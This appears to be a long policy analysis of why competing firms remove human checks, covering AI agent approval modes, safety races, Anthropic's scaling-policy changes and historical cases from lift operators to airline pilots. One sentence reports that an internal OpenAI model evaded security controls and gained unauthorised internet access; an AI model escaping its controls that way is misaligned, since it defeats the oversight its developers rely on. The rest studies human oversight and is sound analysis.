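The maximum risk is similar to *h*, and raising it from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to how often people chose unsafe development. This suggests that raising *h* alone may not stop a race. However, the researchers designed the experiment to test the effects of risk levels and personal attitudes to risk, and the data supported neither hypothesis. They found the matching behaviour afterwards, so it needs a fresh test. A firm with lawyers and insurers may also respond more to a higher *h* than an individual does in a short game.

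### The race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older and more detailed model, which covers developing AI rather than deploying it. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The teams also feel enmity, *e*, which is 0 if they don't mind who succeeds and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for them as a disaster.

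Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all teams are equally cautious. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

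*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they take full precautions.

The chance of disaster in this race rises from 50% to about 67% if the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. But in the two-firm game, information about a rival's precautions can help, because a firm in the middle case keeps its check only if it expects the rival to do the same. AI companies regularly publish information about their models' capabilities, but far less about how often customers' agents run without approval.

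Armstrong and colleagues say their model can describe other races, especially ones that give a large advantage to whoever finishes first. Vendors of agents have no finishing line. They compete for customers every month, a firm that has dropped a check can restore it, and most failures harm one customer at a time. *To regulate or not* (2019) is a little closer to the two-firm game because its careless developers move faster but bear the risk themselves, though it still describes a race to develop AI. Vendors can still reach a dangerous level gradually, like the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, with each one reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

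### How earlier safety races ended

Narayanan and Kapoor, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to develop it, but they consider such races an old problem with known solutions. Firms competed at the expense of safety in the 19th-century US steamboat industry and in meatpacking, mining, garment factories and early aviation. In their account, this happened because firms could pass the cost of poor safety on to others, and because customers and workers struggled to judge how safe a product or workplace was. Regulation ended the races by making firms bear that cost.

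In the two-firm game, liability and fines raise *h*. Labels and certificates can instead show customers which firm has dropped its check. If some customers then leave that firm, it no longer earns 13, and dropping the check may be unprofitable even when *h* is low.

The essay lists these industries without describing how each race ended, so it gives little idea of how long a solution takes. By its dates, the race in mining began in the 19th century and continued into the 20th. The essay acknowledges that regulators could intervene too late if firms adopted AI very quickly, but it reports no sign of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks at the time of writing. Claude Code has since moved to automated approval within about six months, for high-stakes sessions as well as routine ones.

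They also argue that caution has paid in self-driving cars, and compare four companies.

| Company | Approach to safety | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Cautious deployment, voluntary transparency | Best safety outcomes, and ahead of Cruise |
| Cruise | More aggressive deployment | Lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025 |
| Tesla | Aggressive, with accusations of testing on customers | Faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny |
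| Uber | Notoriously lax | Had to sell its self-driving unit |

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause this pattern. Four companies are too few to establish that. Even if caution had no effect, the most cautious of four would come out ahead one time in four. The cause could also run the other way, since a firm that is ahead is freer to be careful, while one that is behind has a reason to take risks. People may also describe a company's safety culture as lax only after it has had an accident. And Tesla was aggressive but hasn't had to leave the market.

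The better evidence is that we can trace some of the steps between an accident and a firm falling behind. Cruise lost its licence after an accident, which the essay considers a big part of why it fell behind Waymo. Uber also had an accident, but the essay claims only that safety was one factor there. Because a regulator took away Cruise's licence, its case is mainly evidence that caution helps a firm compete when a regulator can shut it down. The essay calls regulation's role in self-driving small but helpful, which seems to understate its role in this case. A company doesn't need a comparable licence to let a coding agent run unattended.

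Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as a case that turned out differently. TikTok pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and companies arguably gave safety too little attention. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. Harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to show, and researchers still disagree about the effects. The total harm may therefore be large while *h* stays small.

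AI agents can cause both visible and hidden harm. If an agent deletes a production database, a log will probably show the command, and the customer will know which product to blame. But if an agent copies a password that a criminal uses months later, or wrongly refuses refunds to customers who never complain, no one may ever trace the harm to the agent. Competition should therefore put more pressure on checks against slow or hidden damage than on checks against sudden, visible damage. An approval step guards against both, so a firm that judges it only by the visible accidents it prevents will undervalue it.

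Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, partly because much of it is classified. A military that keeps a human check after its enemy drops one may earn far less than 6. If it earned 0, it would drop its own check in response at any *h* below 10, but at any *h* above 3 it would keep the check as long as the enemy did. A shared rule could therefore work over a wide range of *h* if each side could verify that the other was following it, which is hard with software. The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent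 military need. Little is public about how often officials grant waivers. In Ukraine, where jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, both sides have developed drones that can finish an attack without that link. An enemy that uses jamming makes human control harder to maintain, even if it keeps a person in charge of its own weapons.

### Competing on autonomy and safety together

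Vendors of coding agents compete on safety as well as on autonomy. When Anthropic announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default, it claimed that Team and Enterprise users of the mode produce about 25% more pull requests. That figure may exaggerate the benefit, because people who had chosen auto mode may already have been more productive. In the same announcement, Anthropic compared Claude's resistance to attacks with that of OpenAI's Codex. It also stopped charging subscribers on several plans for the extra computing that the safety classifier uses.

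This kind of competition can strengthen safeguards. If customers compare how often attacks succeed, a vendor with a weak classifier will lose sales, much as a firm that drops its check would lose sales if a label disclosed this. But vendors choose which results to publish. They have less reason to improve protection against harm that neither customers nor outside testers measure.

It isn't clear that a move by OpenAI led Anthropic to change the default. Anthropic's stated reasons concern its users' habits with approval prompts. Gusto, for example, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were turning to bypass mode, which is evidence that customers wanted fewer interruptions. The timing is also inconclusive. Codex had a similar mode by July 2026, before Anthropic changed its default, but Anthropic had already introduced auto mode in March.

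The effects of customer demand and rivalry are hard to separate. A vendor worries more about annoying its customers when they can switch to a competitor, but even a vendor with no rivals would want fewer approval prompts, since people use an annoying product less. Stronger evidence for the effect of rivalry would be a vendor that loosened a default soon after a competitor did, despite its own tests showing that this would increase harm. Documented cases of this are hard to find for agents' approval settings.

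### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The clearest case of a company citing its competitors as a reason to weaken a safety commitment concerns the development and release of models. Anthropic had pledged, under a policy it first published in 2023, to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. It separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain regardless of what others do from stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone.

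The policy says that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive made the same point, saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Pressure from customers is an unlikely explanation for the change, since few would have asked Anthropic to drop a promise about catastrophic risks.

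But Anthropic also says in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do, not in response to a particular move. Anthropic (2026) also cited tests that often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, slow action by governments, and the possibility that one company couldn't meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic's stated reasons aren't conclusive, because blaming competitors makes a company look less responsible for its own decision.

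The old pledge was weaker than it looked. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that an earlier version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. They also note that Anthropic kept all of its existing safeguards. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would make Anthropic's fear about its rivals self-fulfilling.

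Some of the new commitments follow the logic of the middle case in the two-firm game. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable, highly capable model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match their protection and delay its own models until it can. This commitment is fragile because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic will also delay if it has a clear lead, but only while the lead lasts. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

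Companies can also copy each other's safeguards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. This shows that a rival's example can spread a safety practice, at least when companies give up little by adopting it, and they give up much less by publishing a policy than by stopping work on a new model.

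### Calls to slow down together

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. That month, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after an internal model evaded security controls and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

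On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

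In February, Anthropic argued that one company's pause could make the world less safe, yet by November it was delaying a model without any binding agreement. One explanation is that a delay of about six weeks sets the company back only a little. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the delay. Another explanation is that September's statements and OpenAI's pause made Anthropic more confident that its rivals would also hold back, which corresponds to a higher *q*. But Anthropic attributed its delay to safety and security work, and OpenAI paused after an incident of its own, so neither is good evidence that one company slowed down because the other did.

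OpenAI wants common standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't lose out to faster ones. Such standards could work on their own in the middle case, but not at *h* = 2, where each company would still gain by breaking them. According to UA.News, Amodei thinks only legislation can ensure that everyone complies. He also proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, who could give each firm better evidence of what its rivals are doing.

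A private agreement to slow down could also be illegal, because competition authorities might treat it as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be lawful. Within the industry, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, disagrees that developers need to slow down.

These proposals mainly concern how companies train and release new models, and would not by themselves restore an approval step in a customer's agent. Between the September statements and the November delay, Anthropic made auto mode the default for more of its customers. This is consistent with its call for caution if auto mode catches more dangerous actions than tired users do. But vendors could agree to build models more slowly and still compete to make their existing agents ask for approval less often. A slower pace might still help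 deployers by giving them more time to measure how often an agent makes mistakes before a new model replaces it.

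## Human checks that automation removed for good

Machines replaced people in checking jobs long before AI agents existed. Lift operators, metro drivers, mortgage underwriters and robotaxi attendants all had to catch mistakes in time to prevent harm, and automation has replaced some or all of the people in each job. These four cases leave out checks that survived, such as the two pilots in an airliner's cockpit, so they can show how checks are removed but not how often.

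Automation rarely seems to eliminate an entire occupation. The economist James Bessen found that only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, lift operator, had disappeared mainly because of automation, according to Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation*. But a check can disappear while the occupation survives, as happened in underwriting.

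### Lift operators

The operator of an early lift set its speed and direction by hand, brought it level with each floor and decided when people could get on or off. On one Otis lift that the Museum of American Heritage describes, the doors would not open until the operator pressed a separate control. A passenger who misjudged the gap between floor and car could fall before the operator had time to stop the lift.

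Building owners could save wages by removing elevator operators, and strikes gave them another reason to do so. In 1945, a strike by New York's operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs and cost the city $100 million in lost taxes, according to Gizmodo.

How long it took to remove lift operators depends on when a machine could first do their job. Push-button controls replaced only part of it. Inventors were applying for patents on these controls by 1887, as Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* records, but most new lifts still weren't automatic some six decades later, in 1950. The engineer Stephen Nichols, quoted by The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in Dallas. He probably means the first in a large building, since passengers in some smaller ones already worked push-button lifts themselves.

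Once lifts could do the whole job, operators were quickly removed. By 1959, nearly all new lifts ran without an operator, according to GOBankingRates' *6 Jobs From the 1950s That Are Practically Obsolete Today*. The number of operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to their union president's count in Realtime 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*.

Automatic doors and automatic stopping took over the lift operator's physical work. An emergency stop button, a telephone and a recorded voice also eased the change, according to *The Strike That Automated Passenger Lifts*. But nothing in the lift replaced the operator as a witness. A union leader argued in a 1953 article, reproduced by Pessimists Archive, that operators prevented assaults and robberies. Ten years later, some women in New York still refused to board an empty lift.

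Accident and crime figures that compare lifts with and without operators are hard to find, so the argument that removing operators was safe rests mainly on the lifts' design. A mechanism that keeps the doors shut between floors doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

### Metro drivers and attendants

A metro driver watches the track and the platform edge, closes the doors when people are clear, and takes charge if the train stops in a tunnel. Some automated lines keep an attendant on board for the doors and emergencies. At the highest grade of automation, GoA4, trains run with no staff on board. Operators hope to increase capacity, reliability and flexibility and cut costs, according to Community of Metros' *Metro Automation*.

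Driverless trains have run since the early 1980s, but most metro trains still have drivers. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* puts lines with unattended trains (GoA4) at 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length. The *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020), from UITP, the international association of public transport operators, put the total at 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and projected that it would triple by 2023 if confirmed projects went to plan, but it grew by 64%.

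Automation is easiest on new lines, where engineers can leave the driver's cab out from the start and no driver loses a job. Hilotin's *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros (as of 2025)* lists 176 km of driverless line in Riyadh's new network. An operator converting an old line, as Madrid is doing with Line 6, has to upgrade equipment that passengers already depend on and agree new duties with its staff.

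Platform doors keep people off the track, which removes much of the need for a driver to watch for them. Staff in stations and control rooms handle emergencies, so some of the human work has moved off the train.

UITP describes automated metros as safe and reliable, but it represents the industry. Published accident rates for staffed and unattended lines are hard to compare, because unattended lines are newer and more often have platform doors, which would make a line with a driver safer too.

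### Mortgage underwriters

Human underwriters judged whether a borrower was likely to repay. They applied limits to measures such as the debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments). If an application broke one limit but looked strong otherwise, they used their own judgement. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen point out in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit* (2018) that defaults are too rare for an individual underwriter to learn from experience which exceptions are safe.

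Lenders' main difficulty was the surge in refinancing when interest rates fell, which forced them to hire more underwriters. In 1995, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders, released automated underwriting systems. Lenders adopted them slowly at first. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) quotes one lender who saw no net saving, at a time when each approval through Freddie Mac's system cost about $400. In early 1997, the two systems handled less than a quarter of eligible loans. After a refinancing boom, they handled about 60% of the loans the two companies bought in 2001.

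Credit scoring had existed since at least the 1970s, so lenders took decades to apply it to mortgages. But once they had a usable product, most of the change happened in six years.

Early programs that copied underwriters' reasoning failed, and the ones that succeeded instead predicted default from records of past loans. Freddie Mac's system, Loan Prospector, usually rated loans "accept" or "caution". A person still had to underwrite the "caution" loans, so the underwriter's job narrowed to the harder cases. By 2023, lenders were using Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system or a federal scorecard for over 80% of loans to people buying a single-family home to live in.

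Freddie Mac compared human reviewers with a model on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender. The reviewers took six months and accepted about half. Over the first three years, the loans they accepted did about as badly as those they rejected. Applying a one-page scoring sheet to 700 of the loans took a few hours, and foreclosure was almost three times as common among those it marked unsuitable. The lender had already approved every loan, so the reviewers saw few obvious rejects, and Freddie Mac had an interest in its own system. Still, the scoring sheet's results reflected differences in risk among these loans that the reviewers missed.

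Foote and colleagues also report how two versions of Loan Prospector judged the same set of loans. Multiplying the share of loans a version accepted by those loans' relative delinquency rate gives the share of all bad loans that it accepted.

| Who judged the loans | Share accepted | Delinquency among accepted loans (all loans = 1) | Share of bad loans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 51.6% | 1.04 | 54% |
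| 1995 version | 44.8% | about 0.2 | about 9% |
| 2000 version | over 87% | 0.70 | about 61% |

The 1995 version of Freddie Mac's system replaced the human reviewers very well, accepting almost as many loans as they had and stopping most of the bad ones. By 2000, Freddie Mac had grown more confident and was accepting far more loans. An accepted loan was still a third less likely to go bad than one the reviewers had accepted, but about 3.5 times as likely to go bad as one accepted by the 1995 version. The 2000 version also let through more of the bad loans than the reviewers had.

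That wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a lender has to accept some risk of bad loans to do business. But a lender that gave up human review because of the 1995 results would have based that decision on a much stricter check than the one it had five years later.

Removing human underwriters may also have done harm that showed only later, by letting people borrow more and pushing up house prices. Foote and colleagues argue that the new systems had no large effect on prices. If easier credit had raised prices, they would expect faster growth in poorer areas than elsewhere in the same cities, and this didn't happen until after 2002. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that people at all income levels borrowed more, so comparing rich and poor areas would miss the effect.

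Their own test relies on the fact that Loan Prospector applied new statistical rules from the start, while Fannie Mae's system at first only automated the old manual ones. Where early users of Loan Prospector had a market share 3.6 percentage points higher, house prices grew by about 1.5 percentage points more between 1993 and 1997. Early use of Fannie Mae's system had no statistically significant effect. Automating the old rules therefore seems to have had little effect on prices, while the new rules, which allowed higher debt-to-income ratios, raised them.

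The local result is fairly convincing, but it rests on nine early users of Loan Prospector. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend it to the whole country and conclude, under what they acknowledge are strong assumptions, that the new rules can explain more than half of the growth in house prices from 1993 to 2002. Neither study shows that removing human underwriters caused the later crash. Human underwriters could have applied looser limits too, though probably less uniformly. When most lenders use the same few systems, a single rule change affects nearly the whole market at once.

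### Robotaxi attendants

The safety driver in a self-driving taxi watches the road and intervenes if the software makes a mistake, but paying one cancels much of the saving from automation. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in October 2020, after years of testing with safety drivers. Its remote staff can still advise the cars in ambiguous situations.

Waymo's published comparisons show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. This supports replacing ordinary drivers with the software, but it doesn't measure what the attendants contributed. Measuring that would require crash rates for the same cars on the same roads, with and without an attendant.

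Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an attendant in the front passenger seat, and offered its first rides without one in January 2026, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. At first, human monitors still followed the robotaxis in other cars, Hurd (2026) reports in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars*. By August, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without attendants, according to Bonk (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*.

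Hurd thinks Tesla became more confident partly because its software was handing control back to drivers less often. Tesla had changed the software to keep trying to recover from some errors that would once have triggered an immediate handover. This is an improvement when the recovery works, but it means the number of handovers can fall even if the software makes just as many errors. That number is therefore a poor measure of whether the car still needs an attendant.

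Tesla reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The true injury rate could still plausibly be nearly one per million miles. US drivers have roughly one police-reported injury crash every two million miles, so Tesla's record is too short to show that its cars are safer than average.

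Tesla's robotaxis drove mostly on slow streets. In late November, federal files listed 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, none on a highway, and the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph. The files include at least one car with an attendant aboard, so they don't give a crash rate for cars without one. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports. So people still do some checking remotely, and it is too early to say that Tesla has removed human checks for good.

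### Why a removed check rarely comes back

To bring back a check it has removed, a firm has to hire and train people and perhaps rebuild equipment, as well as pay for each review. If the hiring, training and rebuilding cost *K* in total and the firm spreads this over *N* actions, restoring the check pays only if

*d* × *p* × *s* × *L* > *c* + *K* / *N*

where the other letters have the same meanings as in the earlier rule for when a check pays for itself. In that example, an average reviewer saved the firm $0.68 per action and cost $0.50, so the firm kept the check. Suppose the firm had removed it anyway, and that restoring it would cost $100,000, spread over 400,000 actions. That adds $0.25 per action, for a total of $0.75. The firm would now leave the check out, although the risk is the same as before.

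*K* is often large in the four cases. Modern lifts have no hand controls for an operator. Tesla designed its Cybercab without a steering wheel, so an attendant in one could do much less than a driver. Underwriters learned their judgement over years from older colleagues, and a lender that stops training them can't quickly hire replacements.

Prices also adjust after a check is removed. If one landlord brings back lift operators, tenants can compare the rent with that of a building without them. In mortgages, automated underwriting became more lenient than manual underwriting. In 2018, Fannie Mae accepted debt-to-income ratios of up to 50% for loans assessed by its automated system, but usually only 36% for loans underwritten manually, or 45% if the borrower had compensating strengths. Returning to manual underwriting under those limits would stop some people from buying homes whose prices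 may already reflect the larger loans.

Removing a human check also makes it harder to find out whether the check was worth having. Freddie Mac could compare its model with human reviewers because it still had people who could review 1,000 loans. Once nobody does the check, a firm no longer collects evidence of what a person would have caught.

New rules can slow an automated process without restoring the human check that automation removed. The time to close a standard refinancing loan rose from about 20 days in 2005 to about 50 in 2018, as lenders adapted to regulations that followed the financial crisis, but lenders kept using statistical models to assess credit risk.

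### What carries over to AI agents

A lift moves up and down one shaft, so engineers could build a safeguard for each way it was likely to fail. Owners could remove the operator without worrying that the lift would later take on different work. But an agent's deployer can add a tool or broaden an allow rule in a minute, and the agent's track record then covers only part of what it can do.

Two of the cases come closer to this. Freddie Mac nearly doubled the share of loans its system accepted as lenders came to depend on it. Tesla's driverless record comes from slow streets, and AutoGuide points out that airport and cross-town trips would require the same software to handle traffic at over 50 mph. Results from the narrower task would not justify removing the person from the wider one in either case.

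Agents may also lose their checks much faster. Metro operators had to install platform doors and new signalling before they could remove drivers, and building owners had to replace or refit their lifts. Anthropic could change Claude Code's default approval mode with a software update. The physical changes were slow and expensive, but they often replaced human attention with a hard barrier. The nearest equivalents for an agent are running it in a sandbox or not giving it the credentials it would need to act. A classifier that screens each command is more like the underwriting model, because it can be wrong and its vendor can change how strict it is.

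An approval step may be easier to restore. A Claude Code user can return to manual approval with one keystroke, so *K* is close to zero if that person still understands the work. *K* is much larger for a firm that has reassigned its reviewers or let agents run so many jobs that nobody has time to read the requests. The firm can turn the prompts back on at once, but it would then have to find people who can judge the requests.

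## Human checkpoints that survived pressure to remove them

A human checkpoint is a decision that an institution reserves for a person even though a machine could make it. Five have lasted for decades despite pressure to remove or weaken them: the second pilot in an airliner, the people who authorise and launch nuclear weapons, the licensed operators in a reactor control room, the doctor and pharmacist who sign off a medicine, and the second crew member on a US freight train.

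Studying only surviving checkpoints can mislead. Suppose unions defended 80% of the checkpoints that survived and 80% of those that vanished. Union support would have made no difference, but someone who looked only at the survivors could easily conclude that it saved them. The flight engineer is a useful comparison because airlines removed that job from cockpits that still have two pilots.

A check can also survive without working, when an institution still requires a person to do it but that person no longer catches errors that would otherwise do harm.

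### How airline crews shrank to two

In the 1950s an airliner's cockpit could hold a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airlines dropped the navigator and radio operator as equipment improved. They took much longer to remove the flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems.

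Crews had also grown at times. The chronology in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) shows that most US airliners flew with one pilot in 1931. In 1948, regulators required a flight engineer on any transport aircraft with a certified takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped that rule in 1965 and instead assessed whether the crew could handle the workload of each new type of aircraft. It approved the DC-9 for a crew of two the same year.

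Pilots' unions then fought the change one airline at a time. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 for a crew of two, but United Airlines had to fly it with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Pilots at the airline Wien went on strike over the third crew member in 1977 and gave up two years later. In March 1981, after a deal that averted a wider walkout, President Reagan appointed a task force to decide whether two people could safely fly the new DC-9-80 and the planned Boeing 757 and 767.

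The task force had 120 days. Its members held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights and had independent experts reanalyse the accident data. They concluded unanimously that safety did not justify having a third crew member in the cockpit.

Jets with two-person crews had flown in the US since the mid-1960s, and by 1980 they made 42% of scheduled passenger departures. None of the more than four million airline passenger flights that year had a fatal accident, whether the crew was two or three people, so the 1980 record is little help in comparing crew sizes. The task force judged from the longer record that two-person crews had done at least as well as three-person crews.

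In a 1969 study by United and the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the third crew member noticed significantly more air traffic and missed procedures than either pilot. The task force preferred to replace this check with other measures, such as collision-avoidance systems and fewer distractions in the cockpit. Removing the third crew member saved the airlines a salary on every flight.

### One pilot during cruise

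In 2017, Airbus and Dassault approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other slept, according to Forbes BiH. Long flights now carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting, and manufacturers hoped that airlines would need fewer of them. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, described the aim as stretching the legal limits on flight time.

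EU rules require two pilots on all turbojet airliners, and on other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. To get the rules changed, the manufacturers needed to show that flying with one pilot awake would be as safe as flying with two. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study whether it would be. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on literature reviews, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. It compared how two pilots and a lone pilot would handle events such as an engine failure, a fuel leak and a loss of cabin pressure.

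*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes one of the experiments. In September 2024, nine crews each flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. Hydraulic systems failed in the first scenario. In the second, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, and the cabin crew called the lone pilot four times as the passenger's condition changed. The lone pilot had to decide when to recall the resting pilot, who had to wait 15 minutes after waking before acting, because people think poorly just after sleep.

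Four of the nine lone pilots recalled their colleague after the first or second call about the passenger. The other five waited until the fourth call, when a doctor reported a heart attack and wanted the plane to land immediately. In five crews, the returning pilot started to help before the 15 minutes were up. One lone pilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed, and the crew corrected the mistake only after both pilots were back in the cockpit.

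Some results did not favour two pilots. Most lone pilots reported a low workload in the medical scenario, and a returning captain in another crew also overlooked Lisbon's closure at first. Nine crews are too few for statistical analysis, and the resting pilots spent their break awake in a briefing room or coffee bar.

In the other experiment, which used an Airbus A320 simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly dozed off. The final report also estimates that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and finds no device that detects every kind of impairment. After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

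Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two, which is a weaker finding than that one pilot is unsafe. The manufacturers hadn't given details of the systems they planned, so the researchers couldn't judge how well those would work. The second pilot was kept despite this uncertainty because the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to remove the position.

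Flight records alone could hardly meet that burden. If fatal accidents happened once in a million flights, airlines would have to complete about three million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher. The 1981 task force could examine years of ordinary flights by two-person crews, but no comparable record exists for single-pilot airline flights because the rule prohibits them.

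The study also found that airlines would pay for new equipment and training without saving money unless the EU relaxed its limits on pilots' duty time, which the researchers did not expect. EASA now plans to develop the new cockpit technology for use by two pilots first. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly to remain at the research stage for years. The rule already has a small gap, though, because a pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone.

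US regulators tightened a similar rule for business jets. In late September 2026 the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain older Cessna Citations designed for two, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The FAA cited falsified records and other violations by organisations that trained pilots under the exemptions, and an accident rate about twice that of Citations approved for one pilot. But it compared accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown, as AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* points out. If the older jets each flew twice as many hours, the accident rates per hour would be about the same. In October, the head of the FAA said he was open to restoring single-pilot flights if someone could show they were equally safe.

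*A Gamble with Safety* (ALPA, 2024) attributes the excellent US safety record partly to having two pilots. That record can't show what the second pilot adds, because all the airliners carried two. The simulator experiment is more direct evidence that the second pilot still catches errors, though it provides only one example of a corrected mistake.

### Nuclear weapons

The US military's two-person rule bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. Two officers in a missile control centre must act together to launch, and normally a second centre must do the same. But only the president can order a launch, and nobody else has to agree. So the two-person rule protects against a rogue or mistaken officer but not against a bad decision by the president.

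Removing people from the decision to retaliate against a nuclear attack would save very little money, but it would save time when a president might have only minutes to respond. In 2019 the defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the US should consider an automated response because faster missiles were reducing that time. According to the designers of the Soviet Perimeter system, Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system for retaliation in the 1980s but settled on one that left the final step to duty officers in a bunker.

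US policy still requires human authorisation to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use them. The next month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires human action. Neither commitment prevents software from shaping what a president sees before deciding, and secrecy makes it hard to know how much it does.

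People in this chain have caught a serious error. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more. But in August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed missiles onto a bomber, which flew to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours, because several people had skipped inspections that the rules still required.

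### Reactor control rooms

Under long-standing US rules, a licensed operator must be at the controls of a reactor at all times, and a plant with one working reactor needs at least four licensed operators on each shift. Companies that want to build small reactors are pressing to change these rules. As an invented example, if a plant needed 20 operators to fill its shifts and each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $4 million a year, which a small reactor would have less electricity to sell to cover.

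| Plant | Output per year | Operators' cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megawatts | 7.9 million megawatt-hours | about $0.50 |
| 10 megawatts | 79,000 megawatt-hours | about $51 |

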